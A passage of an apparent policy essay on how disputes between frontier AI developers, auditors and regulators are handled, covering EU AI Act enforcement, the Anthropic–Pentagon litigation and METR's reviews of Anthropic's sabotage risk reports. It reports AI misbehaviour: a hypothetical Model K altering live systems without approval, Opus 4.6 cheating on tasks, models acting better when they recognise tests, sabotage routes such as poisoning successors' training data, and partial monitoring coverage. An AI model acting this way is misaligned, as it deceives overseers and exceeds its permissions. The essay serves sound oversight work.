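The Commission can act on its own initiative, but others can prompt it. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a "downstream provider" (a company that builds a product on someone else's model) can file a complaint. The complaint must set out the facts, the provision the company thinks the developer broke, and its reasons for thinking so. For example, a Dutch payroll company that built its software on Model K could complain if it found the model changing customers' records without approval.

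Article 90 allows the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, to send it a "qualified alert" about a model. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The panel has to state its facts and reasons, much as a challenger does in an American nuclear licensing case. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, whereas an admissible contention about a reactor leads to a hearing.

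An outside auditor has no formal standing. It can't use Article 89 unless it also builds products on the model. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The auditor can still send its evidence to the Commission, approach the panel, or help a downstream company with its complaint. Even that company gets only a chance to express its views before the Commission closes the case.

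Sending evidence also carries a risk, because under Article 9 of the Regulation, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the Commission may show them to the accused developer's side. An auditor with notes from a confidential interview should therefore remove anything that would identify the employee before sending them.

### Access to the model

Under Article 2 of the Regulation, the Commission decides how much access it gets, unlike in the Transluce pilot, where OpenAI decides. The Commission issues a decision that lists the tools, components and conditions it wants and sets a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. Sam Altman also promised employee-like access, but under the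 Regulation the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to provide it.

The power has limits. The access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, and the AI Act allows an evaluation only to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance when the developer's documents haven't been enough. If the Commission only wants to know what happened to Model K's 60 missing transcripts, it should request those before requesting the weights.

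The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the Commission does with the model. This keeps the test questions secret but leaves the developer without its own record of the test. If the Commission later reports that Model K altered live systems in 5 of 3,000 tasks, the developer will depend on the Commission's transcripts to check the figure, and the Regulation doesn't give the developer a right to run the test again.

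The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, either through an open call or from the scientific panel. It must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources when judging their independence, and any contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it could count against groups like METR and Apollo, which know frontier models well because they have agreements with the companies that make them.

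A developer can object to an expert in writing. For the objection itself to justify ending the appointment, it has to "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. That's a lot to ask of a company that can't see the expert's contracts with its rivals. (The Regulation also cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, which I hope won't matter.)

### Interim measures

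The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, which roughly means evidence that would establish the breach if it were not rebutted.

A low standard makes sense for a short delay, but the Regulation sets no expiry date for interim measures. A year's delay would be close to a ban on a model that will be replaced by a better one within months.

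The Regulation doesn't mention a hearing before interim measures either. Article 94 of the AI Act probably fills this gap. It borrows a rule from EU product safety law that gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review the measure.

### Preliminary findings and 21 days to answer

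Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings, which are the closest thing to a pleading in the procedure. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The developer answers in writing. The Commission sets a deadline of at least 21 days and can ignore anything that arrives late. The answer can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. Annexes containing only evidence don't count towards the limit as long as they are proportionate. There is no oral hearing, so the developer can't cross-examine the expert who tested its model. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a comment by the law firm CMS on the March draft, called the defence rights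 "tightly structured", which also describes the final text well.

The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with secrets redacted. A confidentiality ring of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts gets nearly everything else without redactions. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from the ring. The file excludes the internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel.

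Nobody in the ring may work for the developer. A member who takes a job with the developer or one of its competitors during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. These rules protect rivals and auditors who gave evidence. They also exclude the engineers who built Model K, the people most likely to notice that a test used the wrong settings.

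The ring can ask the Commission to release a redacted version to the developer, but this could take up most of the time the developer has to answer. Suppose the ring receives the file on day 1 and asks on day 7 to show the engineers a rival's test report. The Commission agrees at once that the information isn't secret. The rival has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission has to wait at least another week after its decision before disclosing the report. The engineers might not see it until day 21, when the answer is due. The developer can ask for an extension, but it has to give reasons and ask before the deadline, so it would be sensible to ask as soon as it expects a dispute over secrecy.

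### Closing, reopening and time limits

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings with a decision. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks a binding commitment, earlier measures don't work, the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Regulation gives these as examples, so there may be other grounds. This flexibility is mostly justified for a model that gains new tools every few months.

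The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. A request for documents or access to the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period. The Commission must still impose the fine within ten years, plus any time the case spends in the EU's Court of Justice. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine.

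Before deleting records, a developer should consider that the Commission could open a case years after any duty to preserve them under an audit contract has ended. Model K's transcripts might then be the developer's best defence.

### What the courts can add

The European Commission collects the evidence, writes the preliminary findings and then decides whether they are correct. This is an inquisitorial procedure with written rights of defence. The EU's courts provide the independent check after the Commission has decided.

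Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over the Commission's fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to its own view of the case. The courts review other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, more narrowly. They examine whether the Commission followed the law and got its facts right, but they generally defer to its complex technical judgments unless it made a manifest error.

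Challenging a decision in court doesn't automatically suspend it, though a judge can order a suspension. A developer could wait years for a ruling in its favor, and by then it may have retired the model. An auditor would find it hard to bring a case, since an outsider generally has to show that the decision affects it directly and individually. If the Commission wrongly closed the investigation of Model K, the auditor would probably have to argue its case publicly rather than in court.

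### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American courts have already reviewed a government's claims about a developer's control of its models. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations in court, winning in California in August 2026 and losing in Washington in September.

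#### Who controls a deployed model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the government's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's record did not explain how the company could do this.

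Anthropic responded with declarations from two executives, who stated that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and can't see the military's prompts. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the same argument in Washington.

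Michael repeated his warning in a declaration on 17 March, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. In the end, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. A notice to admit might have settled this point before anyone filed a lawsuit.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit focused on what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. The company trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the court noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The court concluded that this left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

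Jones Walker, a law firm, had suggested that the technical case for the designation would collapse if the D.C. Circuit read the evidence as the California court had. But the restrictions trained into Claude gave the government another argument. That argument is fair up to a point, since a company doesn't need remote access to influence what its model refuses to do. Other developers also train their models to refuse some tasks, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but these came from the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

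#### Notice and reply

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Anthropic received formal letters on 4 March. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said it didn't receive the written determination until 19 March.

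Anthropic knew that the Pentagon objected to its contract terms, but had no chance to answer the factual case against it before the announcement. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that this violated the company's right to due process. She found no urgency that justified acting before hearing from the company, and thought that Anthropic could readily have corrected the government's misunderstanding of its technology. She relied partly on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit required notice before the government labelled a lidar maker a "Chinese military company".

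The D.C. Circuit took a different view in Anthropic's own case, holding that Anthropic had received prompt notice of the decision and its reasons, followed by a fair opportunity to contest it. The law it applied normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but lets the department delay both when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

#### Two laws and two results

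The main differences between the rulings were:

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Government action | The designation, plus the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted online | The exclusion under § 4713 |
| Anthropic's control | It can't change or disable a deployed model | It trains restrictions into the model before delivery |
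| Notice | Too late, with no proof of urgency | Prompt enough |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The government responded to the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The department won, 2–1 |

Some of this comes from the wording of the laws. Judge Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" as referring to covert acts, not open bargaining over a contract. § 4713 refers to "any person", which more easily includes an American company, and also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. After losing in California, the government relied on this distinction to argue that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

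The same First Amendment applied in both courts, but Judge Lin had a wider set of actions before her. These included Hegseth's order that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. That order made retaliation easier to find, but the two courts still disagreed about why the government acted.

The two courts also deferred to the government to different degrees. Judge Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but found no articulable reason to suspect sabotage even with "maximum deference". The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that when the circuit court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm"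 to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in September. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Courthouse News reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

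On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request still seemed to be pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal the California ruling.

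#### What a regulator could learn

The Pentagon was a customer as well as a public authority, and a customer can always buy from someone else. The case therefore doesn't settle what would happen if a regulator ordered a developer to withdraw a model from everyone. But some of the mistakes Judge Lin found could occur in any dispute over an AI model.

The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The law also required the department to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the department's letters did not include that explanation. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

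A regulator could avoid most of this by having someone outside the negotiations write the assessment and sending the developer a draft before deciding. Even two or three days would have been enough for Anthropic to explain that it couldn't switch Claude off.

### State laws

California and New York leave disputes over their frontier AI laws to the ordinary courts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, and must sue to get them. The developer therefore has the same protections as the supplier in the refrigerator case, including disclosure and a trial at which the state ordinarily has to prove the breach.

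Developers write their own frameworks, and a vague one is hard to breach. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An audit could make that exemption harder to claim. If an auditor warned Model K's developer in March that 60 transcripts were missing, the developer would struggle to defend an April claim that it had tested the model thoroughly.

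New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires an outside audit, so neither contains a procedure for contesting an audit's findings. If the state sues, the developer can dispute the auditor's report as evidence. Otherwise, it can contest the report only as its contract with the auditor allows.

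### Blocking a training run

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed giving the US government the power to block risky training. The law Congress writes would determine what hearing a developer gets, and the two Anthropic rulings show how much an exception for urgent cases could matter. Under Judge Lin's approach, the government would have to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the developer reply in writing before it acted, unless it could show a real emergency. The D.C. Circuit's approach might let the government postpone these steps if the statute merely contained an urgency clause.

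Most training runs last for weeks or months, so there should usually be time for a hearing first. An emergency might arise if a model being trained had started to attack other computers. The following procedure is an illustration of how a law could handle both situations:

1. The agency sends the developer written reasons that identify the training run, the danger, the evidence and the milder measures it considered.
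2. The developer has 10 days to reply, and training continues in the meantime.
3. In an emergency, the agency can stop the run first, but the order expires after 14 days unless a judge or independent panel confirms it.
4. The developer saves a checkpoint, so that it can resume from the same point if it wins.

A two-week stop can be justified on fairly weak evidence. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle for 14 days would cost about $67 million, or less if the developer used them for other work. If a dangerous run would cause $10 billion of harm and the stop would prevent it, the stop is worthwhile when the chance that the run is dangerous exceeds about 0.7%. A one-year ban that cost the developer $5 billion, whether or not the run was dangerous, would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 50%. The agency should therefore have to meet a higher standard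 of proof each time it asks for an extension.

Evidence would be the hardest part. A neutral expert can re-test Model K, but a dispute over a model that doesn't exist yet would rest on forecasts based on smaller models. In many cases neither the agency nor the developer could prove much, so Congress would have to assign the burden of persuasion in the statute.

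## Publishing findings and protecting the auditor

Unlike a regulator, which can fine a developer or order it to stop, a private auditor can usually only publish its findings. A developer that controls publication therefore controls most of what an audit can achieve.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Since 2025, METR and Anthropic have been arguing in writing about sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic writes a risk report and shows METR the unredacted text. METR asks questions, Anthropic answers them and often revises its report, and METR publishes a review.

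The first exchange, about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, began with something close to a notice to admit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions METR expected to rely on. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle over the report. METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of them.

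The second exchange, about Claude Opus 4.6, took three weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the dates:

- *11 February.* Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft report, with the redactions it proposed. The two sides then talked in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document, and METR asked about more than two dozen points.
- *25 February.* METR sent Anthropic a draft review.
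- *3 March.* Anthropic sent back a revised report.
- *4 March.* METR submitted two reviews, one of each version, for Anthropic to check before publication.

#### Where they agreed and differed

Anthropic's report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It examined eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors, and relied on four general claims. METR's verdicts on those claims were:

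| Anthropic's claim | February review | March review |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agree | Agree |

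METR accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor reviewing a model before release wouldn't have that evidence.

METR's two major objections to the reasoning were that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial and behave better in them, and that the tests had missed some bad behaviour. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, although the two sets of runs used different software and different checks for cheating.

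METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three of them had originally called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers when Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. A court would have similar doubts about a witness who changed a statement after talking to the side the original statement hurt.

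#### Why there are two reviews

Anthropic's revision removed two of METR's eight significant issues and six of its fifteen minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, as the main source of misaligned goals, when other training stages might also produce them. METR's March review does not include this objection, and METR upgraded its verdict on the first claim.

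Both major objections survived, as did a complaint about a condition that Anthropic included in its 2025 report but omitted in 2026. The condition was that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. A rival with weaker safeguards could give the model more opportunities for sabotage than Anthropic does.

METR expected the public version of the report to be updated to resemble the March text, but METR (2026) recommends reading the February review because it covers the report as originally received. Publishing only the later review would have made Anthropic's first attempt look more careful than it was, while publishing only the February review would have led readers to blame Anthropic for mistakes it had already fixed. Other auditors should also publish their reviews of both the original and the revised report, much as an amended pleading can show the deleted words struck through.

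METR dropped some of its objections for reasons the public can't see. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained privately, and METR withdrew the objection. METR labels issues resolved this way, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgment.

Anthropic's private answers could also weaken its case. The company told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can do suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes.

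### Judging a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to assess its redactions in the 2025 pilot, and METR used the same four criteria for Opus 4.6:

- *Scope:* what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
- *Justification:* whether METR agrees with the reason the developer gave publicly.
- *Balance:* whether the redaction strikes a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
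- *Materiality:* whether the missing text matters to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that one of the four covered commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. On balance, METR accepted all five, but it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

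METR's definition of materiality is too narrow for a general rule. A redacted passage matters just as much when it is the reason the auditor *agrees* with a claim, because readers then can't check the basis for that agreement. A better test is whether any of the auditor's conclusions would change without the passage. METR came close to this test in 2025, when it identified the redactions that were material to its whole assessment.

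The criteria also let METR comment on redactions in Anthropic's report but gave it no control over redactions in its own review. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made little use of these powers. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. METR wanted future agreements to drop the veto.

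The redactions were much heavier in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern, since an assessment of how much AI speeds up a company's research will inevitably involve its research methods. But the redactions mean readers must take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

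The following procedure for disputed redactions is an illustration based on the four criteria:

1. *A stated reason.* Within five working days of receiving the draft, the developer marks each passage it wants to remove and explains who could misuse the information and how.
2. *Narrower wording.* The auditor either agrees or offers wording that keeps the finding but leaves out the secret.
3. *A neutral reviewer.* If they still disagree, someone who works for neither side reads both versions and decides within another five working days.
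4. *A deadline.* If the developer gives no reason in time, the auditor can publish the passage. The exception is information that could help an attacker, which the reviewer must consider first.
5. *A public note.* The published report marks every removal, gives the reason, and says whether any conclusion depends on the missing text.

Suppose an auditor finds that the monitor for Model K checks only 10% of the engineers' sessions, and the developer objects that an attacker could exploit this figure. The reviewer might replace the figure with "a small minority", so readers would still know that most sessions go unchecked. Removing the whole sentence would be hard to justify. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR published a figure of 10% for Anthropic's monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code.

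The wording of the public note can itself cause a dispute, because METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The neutral reviewer should therefore approve the wording of a note if the developer objects to it. The developer should also have to renew each redaction every year, since a training method that was secret in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2028.

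### The negotiations over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later, promising "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks.

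The companies' positions were changing quickly. The sources said that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but one source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that its existing evaluators decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

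Anthropic's reply presented the company slightly too favorably. METR had already reviewed one Anthropic report when it started on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic could still veto the whole review. But Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the Reuters account relies on anonymous sources describing unfinished negotiations, in which both sides may start by asking for more than they expect to get.

The companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. An evaluator working inside a lab might learn how it trains a model more cheaply than its rivals, then go to work for one of them. Redacting the final report wouldn't stop the evaluator from using what they remember. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The reworded passage in METR's review is an example,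 because changes in training were both a commercial secret and a reason to doubt that the new model was as safe as the old one.

Two of the protections under discussion would have costs for auditors:

- *Lab employees would watch the evaluators at work.* An engineer is less likely to admit that a test went badly with a colleague in the room. Observers make sense when an auditor is handling model weights, but interviews should be private.
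- *Evaluators couldn't work at two labs at the same time.* This is reasonable for an individual. If it covered a whole organisation, however, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and there are few comparable groups to replace it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests other options, including limiting offsite copies and placing evaluators' notes in escrow with a third party. It warns that too much developer control over notes or access could damage an assessment's independence or credibility. Escrow seems the best compromise, because the auditor can't leak the notes by accident and the developer can't delete them. The contract could also require staff to report any move to a competitor, as the EU does for its confidentiality ring.

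### Access, money and jobs

An auditor that wins the right to publish may still hesitate to use it if a critical report could jeopardize its access, its funding or its employees' future jobs.

Even governments can lose access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports of a second refusal by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. Nothing in these reports suggests that the companies were punishing the institute for its findings, but an auditor much smaller than the British government would notice how easily a developer can refuse access.

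A developer could promise an auditor access for a fixed period, such as two years, with a neutral person deciding whether the developer has grounds to end the contract early. The period should not be renewable straight away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that rotating evaluators can reduce the bias that comes from familiarity. Rotation also removes the temptation to please the developer in hope of renewal, though each new auditor must spend its first weeks learning the developer's systems.

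Developers can also pressure auditors through payment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic is paying Faculty, the Accenture company it chose as its first embedded evaluator, and that Anthropic said evaluators shouldn't be paid this way. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. A single developer then couldn't cut off an auditor's income. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so it shouldn't also choose the auditors.

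The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would instead create a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also separates collecting the money from distributing it. A law requiring every frontier developer to contribute would be safer than either voluntary fund, which companies could stop paying into after a bad year.

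Auditors also need protection from lawsuits. A defamation claim could ruin a small nonprofit even if the nonprofit eventually won. The audit contract should bar the developer from suing over findings made in good faith, but let it sue an auditor that deliberately leaks marked secrets.

### AEF-1 and its critic

The main attempt to write rules for evaluators' independence is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The Forum's founder and chair is Transluce, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so one of the auditors that the standard covers also leads the group that wrote it. AEF-1 is a voluntary document of about 19 pages with a checklist for each evaluation. Its conditions include:

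- *Control.* Under section 2.2, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- *Conflicts.* Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including equity stakes.
- *Employment.* The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

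Bak-Coleman objects that the employment question covers only the present. He points to an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while taking part in METR's November assessment of the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate but didn't cover the job discussions. He also found that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI, but didn't appear in that report's checklist. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

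His other main objection is that Section 2.2 prohibits control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't otherwise restrict the arrangement.

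Both gaps are real, and the employment one is easy to fix. The checklist could cover employment in the previous four years and any job offers or talks since the evaluation began. Bak-Coleman learned of the evaluator's job talks from METR's own disclosure, which went further than the standard requires. Banning everyone who had recently worked at a lab would be a mistake, because they often know where a developer's tests are weak. For ties to competitors, Bak-Coleman cites a useful rule from two American heart associations, whose panel members may discuss a recommendation that affects a rival product but can't vote on it. Similarly, a Goodfire employee could contribute technical work on OpenAI's models and leave the conclusions to someone else.

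The Forum has already gone further in an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them. That covers rivals as well as the company under evaluation, though it might not cover a minority investment. The letter also asks for:

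- full editorial control for evaluators;
- a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests in areas such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety;
- one-to-one conversations with staff;
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits;
- funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering.

People involved in AEF-1 contacted Bak-Coleman after his first post and referred him to the standard, and he responded with the criticisms above. He published them on 3 December, so the Forum had hardly had time to answer in public. Better disclosure would fix much of what he describes, but it would not stop an evaluator from hoping to come back next year.

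### Employees who talk to the auditor

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. An engineer who isn't sure what the company's rules allow will probably say little, even if the audit contract provides for interviews. An employee who has permission to talk to an auditor may still send it material that company policy forbids sharing, and the developer could use that breach as an excuse to punish the employee for an honest answer.

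An audit contract could name a secure channel for employees to talk with the auditor and promise that nobody will be disciplined for an honest answer given there. The developer could still act against an employee who sent secrets elsewhere. If the developer and the employee disagreed about which had happened, a neutral person could read the messages before the developer dismissed anyone. Employment law would still apply, and the audit contract might not let employees enforce the promise, so the developer should put it in its staff policies too.

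### Do developers act on what auditors find?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. There is limited evidence on how much influence such findings have. Government testers have found flaws that developers then fixed, and Anthropic rewrote parts of two risk reports after hearing from METR.

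But rewriting a report is much easier than changing how a company works. In its February review, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its Claude Code use, check important reviews with several different AI models, and replace the staff survey with more rigorous tests. METR repeated these recommendations in its March review, but Anthropic had only had the draft for six days, so the repetition doesn't show that it ignored them. A better procedure would require the developer to say within 60 days whether it accepts each recommendation, and the auditor to check six months later what the developer did. Anthropic is also only one company, and it volunteered for scrutiny. A developer forced into an audit might respond quite differently.

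### Choosing a remedy

If the developer and the auditor still disagree when the report is ready, at least five remedies are available. They differ mostly in who has to agree to them.

| Remedy | Most useful for | Who can bring it about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A wrong number or a missing record | Whoever made the mistake | Leaves disagreements about meaning unresolved |
| Published reply | A dispute over what agreed facts imply | Either side, if the contract allows it | Readers have to decide who is right |
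| Re-test | A disputed fact that someone can measure | Both sides, or a panel with the power to order it | The model may recognise the test |
| Delayed release | A serious danger that more work could confirm or rule out | The developer, unless a law or contract gives someone else the power | Does nothing about a model already in internal use |
| Referral to a regulator | A danger the developer won't address, or a finding the auditor can't publish | The auditor, if its contract permits | The regulator may lack the power or staff to act |

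Both sides should correct their errors. If an auditor reports that Model K failed 12 tasks but the transcripts show 10, the auditor should correct the figure in the same place and with the same prominence, and keep the old one visible. A developer that finds an error in its safety case should do the same, particularly if the auditor relied on it.

A reply from the developer suits the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over the early warning threshold, since both had seen the evidence and no test would obviously settle it. The contract could give the developer two pages at the end of the auditor's report, and the auditor one page to respond. If the developer misses the deadline for its reply, the auditor should publish on time and add the reply later, so that the developer can't delay publication by writing slowly.

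A re-test is worth the expense when its result could change what the developer does. If the developer would release Model K whether it failed once in 900 tasks or once in 1,100, a correction or a reply is enough. But if the permitted failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the developer has agreed to respect it, the release should wait for the re-test.

When engineers already use a model, restricting what it can do is the equivalent of a delay. The developer could remove Model K's access to live systems until the re-test is over and still let it write code. This burdens the developer far less than withdrawing the model, so an auditor should need less evidence to obtain a restriction.

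Referral to a public authority is the only remedy that doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but confidentiality terms can prohibit it. The contract should therefore state that nothing in it prevents the auditor from telling a public authority about a serious danger. Transluce, for example, can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, and its agreed process for raising concerns leads to a board committee. If an auditor in that position found a model attacking other companies' computers, it should be able to call a regulator the same day without waiting for the board. It should also be able to send the evidence through a secure channel, with the developer's trade secrets marked so that the regulator can protect them.

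## A worked dispute on a 60-day timetable

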